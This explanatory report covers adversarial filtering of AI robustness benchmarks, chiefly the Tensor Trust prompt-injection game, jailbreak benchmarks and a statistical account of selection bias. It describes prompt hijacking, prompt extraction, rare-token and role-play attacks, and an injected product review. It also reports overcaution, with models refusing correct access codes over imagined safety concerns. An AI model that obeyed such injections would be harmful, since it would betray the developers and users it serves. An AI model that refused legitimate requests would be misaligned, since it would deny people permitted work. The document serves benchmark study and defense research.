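# Filtering attacks and defenses against reference models, and the risk of overfitting a benchmark to the models used to build it

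## What does it mean to filter a benchmark against reference models?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases that researchers run on different AI models to compare them. In a robustness benchmark for language models, most of the test cases are inputs written to make a model misbehave. The people who build these benchmarks rarely use every input they collect. They first run the candidates on a few reference models and keep only the ones those models get wrong. This makes the benchmark shorter and harder, but it also makes its contents depend on which reference models were used.

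Researchers in language understanding call this adversarial filtering. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, define it as a pipeline that produces candidate examples, plus a selection step that keeps those that one or more models answer incorrectly. Researchers developed the method on common-sense and reading questions, and builders of security benchmarks now apply it to attacks.

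### Items, attacks and defenses

An item is one test case in a benchmark, such as a question or an attack. An attack is an input that a person writes or a program generates to make a model break its instructions or its safety training. An attack meant to get harmful content out of a model whose training should prevent it is usually called a jailbreak. Prompt injection is a different term, which *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins et al., 2023) uses for cases where a malicious user or outsider controls part of the text a model reads and uses it to defeat what the system's designer intended. When the attacker plants that text in outside material, such as an email or a web page, researchers call it indirect prompt injection.

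Suppose a bookshop uses a language model to summarise customer reviews. A publisher posts a review of its own novel that includes a line telling the model to call the book the best of the year. If the summary does so, the injection worked. The shop's developer might add a defense, which here means instructions placed around the untrusted text. One sentence before the reviews and one after would tell the model to summarise everything in between and never treat it as a command. The same injected line may succeed against one wording of the defense and fail against another, so some benchmarks treat each attack-defense pair, meaning one attack run against one defense, as one test item.

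Suppose the developer collects 100 planted reviews, tries them on models A and B, and keeps the 12 that fool both. A and B are reference models because their results decided what went into the test. A third model, C, that played no part in writing, generating or selecting the reviews is a held-out model. The filter rule here is that a review must fool both reference models. Other rules are common. Tensor Trust, for example, requires success against at least two of three reference models. Terms vary between papers, which also refer to development, adversary, screening or filtering models.

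The usual score is the attack success rate. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, define it through a judge, a program that marks each response 1 if the attack achieved its goal and 0 if it did not. For a model M and a benchmark B:

attack success rate(M, B) = attacks in B that succeed on M ÷ all attacks in B

If 6 of the 12 reviews left after filtering fool model C, the attack success rate against it is 50%. Over the original 100 reviews, it might have been 8%. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which attacks are in the denominator to interpret either one.

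### Why builders filter

Most attacks fail. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Of the 271,588 attempts left after the organisers removed duplicates, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, gathered 194,331 unique attacks through an online game, and 10,935 of them (under 6%) passed the game's threshold for success. Each attempt targeted a single model, so the attacks that failed might have worked on other models. Still, a benchmark that kept them all would use about 95% of its computing on attacks that failed the first time, and Bazinska and colleagues kept 210 of theirs.

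Easy items cause a related problem on tests of ability, because strong models are hard to tell apart when they all score near the top. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) began with 599 candidate tasks on which frontier models scored consistently high. Its builders ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on groups of tasks ("worlds") and kept the 11 worlds with the lowest average scores on their hardest tasks. Ten became the benchmark and the other became a public development set.

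The alternative is a much bigger test. Bowman and Dahl point out that a rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as a rise from 80% to 81%, namely one in twenty, but that detecting it reliably takes about a hundred times as many items. (That looks high. A plain binomial calculation, treating the two models' errors as independent, gives a factor nearer 12, which is still a lot of extra questions to write and check.)

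Evaluators can also search for new attacks on every model under test instead of using a fixed list. This takes a lot of computation and makes scores hard to compare. As Zhang and colleagues note, an automated search produces different prompts for different models, often with unequal amounts of computation, and small changes in its settings can shift the success rate a lot. With a fixed list, the builders run the search once, when they construct the benchmark, and every model then faces the same prompts.

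### Three ways to build a filtered set

The simplest procedure filters an existing pool of questions. The builders run every question on the reference models, record which models answer each one correctly, apply the filter rule, and have people check the questions that remain. *ARCH-B* (2026) used this procedure to build a benchmark for models that take images as well as text. It generated 2,200 questions and put them to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1. A question went forward if at most two of the four models answered it correctly. That left 1,013 questions: 147 that no model got right, 256 that one did, and 610 that two did. A limit of one correct answer would have left only 403. The manual check matters because a question that every model misses may be ambiguous or broken rather than difficult.

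In the second procedure, people write new items while a model answers them live. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) rightly treats this as separate from filtering a pool, because the writer can study the model's mistakes and adapt to them. The standard example is the dataset from *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement is definitely correct given a passage, definitely incorrect, or neither. A paid writer receives a passage and one of these labels, writes a statement to match, and immediately sees the probability the model assigns to each label. If the model picks the wrong label, the writer explains what probably misled it. If not, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round of collection and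 ten in later rounds. Two other people then check each apparent model error, and a third breaks ties. Only errors that pass this check can enter the test set.

The third procedure also automates the writing of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from an older benchmark and ran existing attack algorithms on four small open models, which produced a large pool of disguised versions. A selection step then chose the test prompts from this pool. In its simplest form, it counts how many of the four models each prompt succeeded against and keeps the prompts with the highest counts. The reference models therefore influence both how the algorithms shape the prompts and which prompts are kept. The team then tested the selected prompts on 13 held-out models to see whether they were useful beyond the original four.

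Real projects mix these. Bazinska and colleagues had players write attacks live, each against one of seven models, then resubmitted every successful attack to all seven and kept those with the highest average score. Each attack in that benchmark therefore passed two selections, both based on the same seven models.

### Where the method came from

The term "adversarial filtering" comes from *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. The researchers wanted wrong answers that could not be identified by their style. For each video caption, a language model wrote 1,023 possible endings, and the method used nine at a time. On every pass, the researchers split the data at random and trained a group of small classifiers on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones. In the other part, they replaced machine-written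 endings that the classifiers detected with ones that the classifiers misclassified as real. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. People then removed gibberish and any false ending that was too plausible.

When SWAG was published, the best models scored below 60% on it and humans scored 88%. Within months, Google's language model BERT passed 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) traced this result to the endings themselves. BERT still chose correctly 74.8% of the time when it was given only the endings, without the caption, because the machine-written endings contained patterns that the small classifiers had missed. Filtering again with BERT left accuracy at around 75%, because all the candidate endings available to the filter were recognisable as machine-written. The team therefore generated new endings with OpenAI's GPT and filtered them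 with the larger version of BERT. On the resulting benchmark, HellaSwag, humans scored 95.6% and no model reached 50%. The filter model still scored highest of all the models tested, at 47.3%, though Phang and colleagues later found that filter models usually drop in the ranking.

Retraining a large model on every pass is slow, and the method needs a supply of replacement answers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, removed both requirements with an algorithm named AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. AFLite writes nothing new and only deletes. It starts by having a reference model, in this case BERT's stronger relative RoBERTa, turn each item into a list of numbers, its embedding. This happens once. Then comes a loop:

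1. Split the remaining items at random, train a weak classifier (here a logistic regression) on the embeddings in one part, and have it predict the answers in the other. Do this many times with new splits.
2. Give each item a predictability score, the number of correct predictions for it divided by all predictions for it. Only classifiers that did not train on the item count.
3. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a set number per pass, and none below a set threshold.
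4. Repeat until a pass deletes fewer than the set number or the pool gets too small.

In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two nouns fits a blank. The pool held about 47,000 questions before filtering. Each filtering pass trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 questions each, then deleted up to 500 questions for which at least 75% of the predictions were correct. On the first pass, an average question received about 50 predictions from classifiers that had not trained on it, so 38 correct predictions made it eligible for deletion. The filtered set had 12,282 questions.

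AFLite keeps the items whose answers a simple classifier cannot predict from the reference model's embeddings, on the theory that predictable answers rest on accidental cues. A full model doesn't have to fail an item for AFLite to keep it. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) developed that theory in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* and tested the algorithm on other datasets. On SNLI, an older inference dataset, RoBERTa's accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 62.6% after filtering. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 88.3%, so the loss of data explains only about four points of the drop. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the removal of accidental cues can't explain the whole drop. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may also delete questions that are easy for legitimate reasons.

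Adversarial NLI added repeated rounds of data collection. In the first round, writers tried to fool BERT. In the second, they faced RoBERTa, trained on the older datasets plus the first round's data. The third round added the second round's data to the training set and brought in passages from news, fiction and speech. From the second round on, each attempt met a model drawn at random from several trained copies, so that writers couldn't exploit one copy's quirks. Fooling the model became harder after the first round. The share of attempts that ended in a confirmed error fell from 18.3% to 8.1%, then was 8.6% with the more varied passages. Nie and colleagues saw this process as a way to keep a benchmark useful, since anyone can collect another round when models catch up.

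### Two meanings of overfitting

People who call a benchmark overfitted may mean either of two things. The more familiar is that developers train or tune their models until the scores rise without a matching improvement in the underlying ability. Repeated work against any static target tends to have this effect, even if developers don't intend it. Keeping attacks secret makes this harder, which is partly why Bazinska and colleagues left their strongest attacks out of the public dataset. The 210 benchmark attacks averaged a score of 0.56 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for the public ones. Dziemian and colleagues published their test software but only a small part of their attacks, and they plan regular new competitions.

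The other complaint, which is specific to filtered benchmarks, is that the benchmark fits its reference models. In an extreme case from Adversarial NLI, the BERT model that the writers worked against scores exactly 0% on the first round's test set, because the set includes only items that the model got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same two older datasets, scores 47.6%. RoBERTa is the better model, but the two are only between one and about four points apart on those datasets' ordinary tests.

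Bowman and Dahl point out that a new model can climb such a leaderboard by making fewer errors than the reference model or merely by making different ones, because the filter removed the items that the reference model got right, including those that would expose the new model's own errors. Phang and colleagues add that, in the extreme, a set might become so specialised in one model's errors that it no longer measures the ability it was meant to test. Keeping the items secret doesn't prevent this, because the distortion comes from using reference models to select the items, which happens before any developer could train on them.

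## How did Tensor Trust select its attacks and defenses?

The benchmarks described so far select questions or attacks. Toyer and colleagues used the same three reference models to select both attacks and defenses from Tensor Trust, an online game whose data became a test of prompt injection. They also published scores for reference and held-out models side by side, which makes Tensor Trust a good case for studying the effects of this kind of selection.

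### The game

The game simulates a bank. Each player has an account with money in it and protects it with three pieces of text: an opening defense, a secret access code and a closing defense. When a visitor tries to get in, the game puts the visitor's text between the opening and closing defenses and sends all three to a language model. If the model replies "access granted", the visitor gets into the account.

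Suppose a player picks the code "marmalade". In the opening defense, the player might tell the model that a visitor is about to type a password. In the closing defense, the player might tell it to reply "access granted" if the visitor typed "marmalade" and "access denied" otherwise. The game saves this defense only if the model grants access when it receives the code. Attackers can then type anything. They see the model's reply but not the defenses or the code. A successful attacker takes a share of the defender's money, and a failed attack earns the defender a small reward.

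Toyer and colleagues included an access code because real applications have to keep processing legitimate input. Without the code, a defender could win by making the model refuse everything. The code also gave attackers two ways to gain access. In prompt hijacking, the attacker overrides the defense so that the model grants access without the code. In prompt extraction, the attacker gets the model to reveal enough of the defense to work out the code, then enters it. Players often wrote the code into their defenses, which encouraged extraction. The team built a separate benchmark for each type of attack.

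Players eventually submitted more than 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defenses, and later players could choose between three models. The benchmarks use only the first 127,000 attacks and 46,000 defenses, from a period when every account ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model therefore shaped the data before anyone filtered it. Players could save only defenses that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they had an incentive to reuse attacks that worked against it. One popular trick was to include a rare token (a piece of text that the model processes as a single unit) that GPT-3.5 Turbo can't repeat properly. This often made the model ignore the defender's instructions. Players could also read the attacks on their own accounts and copy the good ones, so successful tricks spread in waves.

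### From game data to attack-defense pairs

The team started with 39,371 unique defenses. They removed near-duplicates and defenses with long access codes, because long codes were often prompt injections themselves. They then ran each remaining defense with its correct code on three reference models, PaLM 2, Claude Instant 1.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and kept it only if at least two granted access. This left 3,839 defenses, about one in ten. The team gives one count for all these steps, so it's unclear how many defenses were removed by the reference models and how many as duplicates.

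The model check was meant to remove defenses that relied on quirks of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It did the opposite of adversarial filtering, since it kept the defenses on which the reference models did well.

For hijacking, Tensor Trust selected attacks that had beaten at least one account without containing that account's code. It dropped attacks that players had used against only one account, assuming such attacks wouldn't work against other defenses. This left 1,586 suspected hijacking attacks. For extraction, it selected 2,326 attacks that either made the model print the code exactly or were immediately followed by the attacker typing the right code. Up to this point, only GPT-3.5 Turbo had influenced the choice of attacks.

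For the adversarial filter, the team then paired attacks and defenses at random, ran each pair on the three reference models, and kept it if the attack succeeded on at least two. Finally, they read the remaining pairs and removed those they didn't expect even a well-aligned model to get right. For example, some access codes were still injections, and some supposed hijacks were extraction attempts that had hijacked the model by accident. The finished benchmarks have 775 hijacking pairs and 569 extraction pairs.

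The definition of "access granted" also varied between steps. When the team checked defenses, the reply had to consist of that phrase alone, apart from punctuation and emoji. For filtering attacks and for the final scores, the reply only had to begin with the phrase. Toyer and colleagues loosened the rule because the Llama models often granted access and then added advice on using it responsibly.

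The paper also contradicts itself. The caption of its main results figure says the defenses are valid on all the reference models and the attacks beat at least one, but the text says two out of three for both. The scores support the text. If every defense worked on all three models, each model would accept close to 100% of the codes, but on the hijacking benchmark they accept between 78% and 89%. And if every attack must beat two of the three models, at most one model can resist any given attack-defense pair, so the models' robustness scores can't add up to more than 100%. They add up to 74.5% for hijacking and 66.5% for extraction.

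### What the models scored

The benchmarks use two measures. Robustness is the share of pairs in which the attack fails, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. Defense validity is the share of defenses under which the model grants access when it receives the correct code. A good model should score high on both. The team tested nine models, all from 2023 or earlier:

| Model | Role | Hijacking robustness | Defense validity (hijacking set) | Extraction robustness | Defense validity (extraction set) |
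|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | reference | 18.4% | 89.2% | 12.3% | 91.1% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | reference | 45.9% | 77.6% | 42.1% | 81.8% |
| PaLM 2 | reference | 10.2% | 89.3% | 12.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4 | held-out | 84.3% | 81.7% | 69.1% | 89.5% |
| Claude 2.0 | held-out | 53.1% | 52.7% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | held-out | 66.1% | 19.1% | 44.9% | 17.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | held-out | 49.4% | 27.2% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
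| Llama 2 Chat 70B | held-out | 50.1% | 45.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Code Llama 34B | held-out | 41.1% | 63.7% | 33.3% | 69.6% |

Tensor Trust shows the three reference models in gray rows in its tables because it used them to validate the defenses and filter the attacks. Their high validity and low robustness are largely a result of that selection. Under the two-of-three rule, the three models can't average more than 33.3% robustness on the finished test, however robust they are in general.

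The reference models can still differ a lot within that limit. If the models replied the same way when the team retested them, about a quarter of the hijacking pairs succeeded against all three, and only Claude Instant resisted another 46%. Toyer and colleagues attribute Claude Instant's higher score partly to real resistance to injection and partly to its tendency to refuse when it shouldn't.

Tensor Trust measures validity because of that habit. A program that replied "no" to everything would score 100% on robustness and 0% on validity. Llama 2 7B ranks second to GPT-4 on hijacking robustness, but it accepts the correct code only 19.1% of the time. The team found that the smaller Llama models often refused to follow either the defense or the attack because of imagined safety concerns. In one case, the 7B model rejected the correct code, saying it would be unethical to deny people access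 over something as personal as a password.

The 70B version follows the defender's instructions better than the 7B version, with 45.4% validity, but resists fewer hijacks. On robustness alone, the smallest Llama would look the safest, mostly because it was the least usable.

A developer would want to know how often a model both accepts the code and resists the attack on the same pair. The paper doesn't give this figure, but its two published scores put limits on it. If we count one defense per hijacking pair, GPT-4 must get both right on at least 66.0% of pairs (84.3 plus 81.7, minus 100) and at most 81.7%. Llama 2 7B can't do better than 19.1%, and Claude 2.0 could be anywhere from 5.8% to 52.7%. GPT-4's minimum is higher than the maximum of every other model in the table, so its lead doesn't depend on how the two measures are weighted.

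Small gaps between models' scores are less meaningful, because a score near 50% on 775 pairs has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The hijacking scores of the 13B and 70B Llama models are therefore indistinguishable.

### How the choice of defenses handicaps other models

Defense validity measures whether a model can follow simple instructions, but the choice of instructions depended on particular models. People wrote them for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Tensor Trust kept only those that worked on at least two of the three reference models. This excluded any defense that only Claude 2.0 or only Llama 2 would have followed.

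The Claude models show how this can hurt. Many players used role-play in their defenses, telling the model that it was a security system. When one defense gave Claude Instant an invented name for this role, the model replied that it was really a chatbot called Claude. It also refused more often when a defense touched on subjects it treated as sensitive, such as security or violence. Claude 2.0 had similar problems and was more likely to treat the correct code as an attack, which helps explain its validity of only 52.7%.

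A developer building on Claude 2.0 would notice that the password didn't work and rewrite the instructions. The benchmark has no equivalent step for held-out models. Players tested their defenses on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the game, and the filter tested them on it again. So Claude 2.0's validity of 52.7% measures how well it follows defenses chosen for other models, and probably understates how well it would follow defenses written for it.

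The same mismatch can raise a model's robustness score. An attack is also a set of instructions, often with its own role-play, and a model that does not follow the defense may not follow the attack either. Choosing defenses to suit the reference models can therefore make a held-out model look less useful and more secure than it would with defenses written for it.

Among the held-out models, only GPT-4 has validity close to that of the reference models. Toyer and colleagues speculate that this is because OpenAI made both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the two can follow similar kinds of defense.

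Input format also affects validity and resistance to attacks, so the team looked for a format for each model family that gave good results on both. Chat models receive messages labelled by role, such as "system" for the developer's instructions and "user" for the person typing, and the format differs slightly between model providers. For Claude, the team put tags around the attacker's text. For PaLM 2, they presented the opening defense as an earlier message from the bot.

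This was a sensible attempt at fairness, but the choice of roles can affect the scores. Tensor Trust tested five arrangements of roles for GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 random samples from each benchmark. On the hijacking samples, robustness ranged from 19% to 31% and validity from 86% to 99%. Tensor Trust describes these differences as small, which is fair when the question is whether role labels stop prompt injection. However, the 12-point spread in robustness is larger than several of the gaps between models in the table. Some of it will be noise, since the standard error on 100 samples is about four points. The samples also may not be typical, since validity with the arrangement used in the game was 99% on them but 89.2% on the full benchmark.

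### Selection or real robustness?

GPT-4 resisted 84.3% of hijacking attacks and GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted 18.4%. Some of that 66-point gap surely reflects the progress OpenAI made between the two models, but selection may account for some of it too. Players developed the attacks against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the team then kept attack-defense pairs partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on them, while GPT-4 was not used in either step.

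The team suggests that GPT-4 scored as it did because it is more resistant to attacks that exploit known weaknesses of GPT-3.5, such as the rare token and role-play attacks. That could mean that GPT-4 is harder to attack in general, or that it lacks the particular flaws that players had spent weeks learning to exploit. GPT-4 may well have flaws of its own that people playing against GPT-3.5 Turbo had no reason to look for.

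Toyer and colleagues don't compare the models' scores before and after the adversarial filter. Before filtering, they had random pairs of attacks and defenses, and scoring all nine models on a sample of these would show how much the filter lowered each model's robustness score. They must have had these results for the three reference models, since they needed them to do the filtering, but they report neither the success rates nor the number of pairs they tried. Testing the other six models would have taken an extra run. The comparison would isolate only the effect of the last selection step, because the attacks in the random pairs had already succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo in the game.

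No two rows in the table can replace this comparison either, because the held-out models differ from the reference models in size, developer and training as well as in their role.

Selection bias undermines some conclusions less than others. The three Llama 2 Chat models were all held out and come from the same family, so selection is less likely to explain the differences between them. Selection also can't explain why Claude Instant scores higher than Code Llama on robustness in both benchmarks (45.9% to 41.1% on hijacking and 42.1% to 33.3% on extraction), because the filter favoured pairs on which Claude Instant failed. Needless refusals might account for some of that lead, though.

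### How researchers use it in 2026

The nine models in the table are long out of date, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. But three papers from 2026 still use the attack-defense pairs to test protective training, by comparing the same model before and after it.

In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to rank instructions by source, so that, for example, a platform's rules outrank a user's request. Before this training, the model resisted only 25.8% of hijacking attacks and 16.7% of extraction attacks. That seems much worse than Llama 2 7B, which resisted 66.1% and 44.9%, probably because the newer model is better at following instructions, including an attacker's. But Bolliger and Jäger don't report defense validity, so we can't confirm this from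 their results.

They also changed the test. They put both the opening and closing defenses in the system prompt and only the attack in the user's message, so the closing defense no longer came after the attack. They counted a hijack as successful if "access granted" appeared anywhere in the reply. These changes make it risky to compare their scores with the 2023 ones.

Because Bolliger and Jäger left out validity, a model could score well by refusing indiscriminately. The most robust version of their model averaged 96.9% over the two benchmarks this way, and it refused 57.6% of the harmless prompts in a separate test. They marked its Tensor Trust score as degenerate and warned that nothing computed within the benchmark would reveal the problem. That is true of the version they ran, but the original benchmark includes a check that they could have used, which is to give the model each correct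 access code and count how often it still grants access.

Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, did track validity. The method adds small trained components to a model with fixed weights, and these mark untrusted text as something to read but not obey. Without the components, 68.9% of hijacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B and 35.3% against Qwen3.5-9B. With them, the rates fell to 4.4% and 6.4%, while defense validity fell by about four percentage points. The unprotected Llama model's robustness was therefore 31.1%, about five points above Bolliger and Jäger's result for the same model. Before running these tests, Penman screened the rows and corrected the scoring, having found one defect in Tensor Trust and three in the software that another project uses to run it.

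In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), including Toyer, used Tensor Trust to evaluate GPT-5-Mini. They tested its robustness when a user's message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction. After training, robustness rose from 86% to 94% for system messages and from 76% to 91% for developer messages. To check that the model wasn't just refusing more, they changed the defenses so that the user's request was allowed, for instance by stating that the PIN wasn't secret. This check serves much the same purpose as defense validity. The model's score on it fell only from 91% to 90%.

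Comparing one model before and after training avoids some of the problems with the 2023 table, because both versions come from the same held-out model, which didn't help choose the pairs. But the result can still reflect the more familiar kind of overfitting, in which the training resembles the test. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that Tensor Trust contains tasks similar to those in their training data, which includes protecting passwords and PINs. Penman states that nothing in the training data resembles access-control prompts, but an appendix to the same paper describes 4,800 training items in which the marked text contains an access code and the model has to grant or deny access. Because the model has trained on this kind of task, the drop on Qwen3.5-9B is weaker evidence that the method works on unfamiliar tasks, even though the attacks may be new to the model.

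## How does selection change the scores?

Tensor Trust's table can't show how much of GPT-4's lead came from selection, but basic probability can show which models a filter penalises and, under stated assumptions, by how much. Both depend on how similar the models' weaknesses are and how much luck affected which items stayed.

### A formula for the bias

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Let p_M(i) be the probability that item i succeeds against model M on a single run, and let m_M be the average of p_M(i) over the whole candidate pool. Without a filter, the expected attack success rate against M is m_M.

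Suppose the builders run every candidate once on a reference model R and keep the ones that succeed. Assume also that runs are independent given the item, meaning that once we know an item's chances of success against R and M, the result of one run doesn't help us predict the result of another.

Item i survives with chance p_R(i), so about N × m_R items survive from a pool of N. The chance that item i survives and then also beats M is p_R(i) × p_M(i). For a large pool, dividing the expected number that do both by the expected number that survive gives:

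expected success rate on M = average of (p_M × p_R) ÷ m_R

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average of p_M × p_R therefore equals m_M × m_R + Cov(p_M, p_R), and the formula becomes:

expected success rate on M = m_M + Cov(p_M, p_R) ÷ m_R

To get R's own score on a fresh run, put R in place of M. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so:

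expected success rate on R, fresh run = m_R + Var(p_R) ÷ m_R

The first term in each formula is the model's score on the unfiltered pool, and the second is the selection bias. The covariance is positive when attacks that work well on R also tend to work on M, so selection hurts models that share R's weaknesses the most. If the two models' weaknesses are unrelated, the covariance is zero and M scores the same as on the pool, however few attacks the filter keeps. If M is strong where R is weak, the covariance is negative and M looks better than it does on the pool. For a given covariance, the bias is larger when few attacks succeed on R.

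Holding a model out doesn't protect it from this bias. A held-out model M with the same chances as R on every item would get the same fresh-run score as R. More generally, M's bias is R's bias multiplied by Cov(p_M, p_R) ÷ Var(p_R), where p_M and p_R are the two models' chances on each item. This ratio is usually below one, but it can exceed one if M's chances rise more steeply than R's across the same attacks.

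The formula works for any filter if we replace p_R(i) with the chance that the filter keeps item i. For example, some evaluators filter out questions that a model may have seen in training. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) warns that the remaining questions may no longer represent the original benchmark.

The effect on scores reverses when builders keep items on which the reference models behave well, as Toyer and colleagues did with their defenses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, similarly kept unethical medical requests in Japanese only if at least two of five models refused them, which cut 3,350 requests to 1,935. The rule was meant to select harmful requests, but it also removed harmful ones that at least four of the five models didn't refuse. The team then built multi-turn attacks from the remaining requests and tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini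 2.5 Flash, which were both used in the filter. This should make those two look somewhat safer, but it's hard to say by how much, because refusing a plain request and resisting a multi-turn attack are different skills.

Evidence on the covariance between real models comes mostly from ordinary questions rather than attacks, but it suggests that models share many weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of results and 60% on another, about double the baseline or more. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A filter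 based on one developer's model can therefore lower the scores of other developers' models too.

The formula uses how often two models fail on the same item, whatever their wrong answers are, and neither measure gives exactly this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a closer measure. Each model answers every question five times, and the measure compares all 25 pairings of runs from two models. It divides the number of pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one model is wrong. A benchmark builder would need repeated runs like these to estimate p_M(i) for each item.

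### An example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 attack-defense pairs of three kinds:

- 100 beat every model with probability 0.8.
- 100 beat R with probability 0.8 and every other model with probability 0.05.
- 800 beat any model with probability 0.05.

Across the whole pool, attacks succeed against R 20% of the time (80 + 80 + 40 successes out of 1,000) and against the held-out model M 12.5% of the time (80 + 5 + 40). M is therefore more robust by 7.5 percentage points.

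The builders now keep the pairs that beat R on one run. They can expect 200 to survive: 80 that work on every model, 80 that work mainly on R, and 40 weak ones that succeeded by chance. On a fresh run, these 200 pairs beat R 130 times (65%) and M 70 times (35%). The gap between the models has grown from 7.5 points to 30, although neither model has changed. In the formula, the variance is 0.09 and the covariance is 0.045, so M's bias is half of R's. Its rate rises by 22.5 points and R's by 45.

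Suppose the builders add a second reference model, S, with the same chances as M on every pair, and require each attack to beat both R and S. Only about 70 pairs remain, and 64 of those work on every model. The rates on fresh runs are about 78% for R and 74% for M. Adding S removes most of the attacks that exploited R's particular weaknesses, so R and M look closer than they were on the pool. It also makes M look much worse in absolute terms.

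| Pairs kept | Expected number | R, selecting run | R, fresh run | M, fresh run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All candidates | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Those that beat R | 200 | 100% | 65% | 35% |
| Those that beat R or S | 255 | 78% | 57% | 33% |
| Those that beat R and S | 70 | 100% | 78% | 74% |

None of these filtered rates is a good estimate of how often attacks from the pool succeed. M's rate is 12.5% on the pool and 33% to 74% on the filtered sets.

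### Luck in the selecting run

The selecting run is the run that decided whether an item stayed. In the example, every pair that passed the filter on R had succeeded against R in that run, so reusing the result as R's score would give an attack success rate of 100%. On a fresh run the rate drops to 65%, even though R is no safer, because some pairs had passed by luck and didn't succeed again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When we pick cases for an extreme measurement, their next measurement tends to be less extreme.

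Selection also biases scores when developers choose models or settings instead of items. Selecting the best result makes the winner's score too high, whereas R's score is too low when items are selected because R fails them. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the scores that tuning procedures reported for their winning configurations with a reference value from repeated simulation. On maths and law questions, the reported scores were consistently too high.

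If models answer deterministically, meaning that they give the same reply every time, each p_R(i) is either 0 or 1. The variance is then m_R × (1 − m_R), and the fresh-run formula gives exactly 100%, because R fails every item in the filtered set on every run. For example, BERT has 0% accuracy on the first round of Adversarial NLI. M's score becomes the share of R's failures that M also fails.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions filtered against GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two further OpenAI models for questions without images. Exact-answer questions passed only if every model got them wrong, and multiple-choice questions only if all but one did. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed and went on to human reviewers. On the finished set, the four main models scored between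 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). Phan and colleagues attribute these nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers and lucky guesses, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

That explanation is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the set, and the rule allowed one model to answer each of them correctly. The four models' scores could therefore have added up to 24% with no luck at all, and they add up to only 19.4%. Reviewers also revised questions after the filter. Accuracy on the exact-answer questions alone would be a cleaner test, because every reference model scored zero on those in the selecting run. (Some of the remaining failures aren't the models' fault either, since *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or unphysical reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions.)

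Builders can reduce the role of luck by running each candidate several times. Suppose they run the 1,000 pairs five times on R and keep those that succeed at least three times. Almost none of the 800 weak pairs pass. R's attack success rate is 82.5% on the runs used for selection and 79.6% on fresh ones, a drop of about three points instead of 35. But M's rate also rises, from 35% to 42%, because the filter is better at finding pairs that succeed against R, including those that succeed against every model. More runs make R's reported score more reliable without making the set more representative of the pool.

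AFLite's predictability score also limits the role of luck, because it averages many classifiers' predictions. Phang and colleagues kept this averaging when they adapted AFLite to filter test items with classifiers trained on separate training data.

### Any, most or all

Builders who use several reference models must decide how many of them have to fail an item for it to be kept. This choice affects both the rankings and the overall level of the scores.

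The **any** rule keeps an item if it beats at least one reference model. On the selecting runs, this rule can't change the order of the reference models. Suppose f_A of the N candidates beat reference model A. All f_A of these items survive, because the rule drops only items that every reference model passed. If K items survive in total, A's attack success rate changes from f_A ÷ N to f_A ÷ K. N and K are the same for every reference model, so the filter multiplies all their rates by N ÷ K and preserves their order and ratios. In the example, R and S start at 20% and 12.5% and end at about 78% and 49%, so R's rate is still 1.6 times S's.

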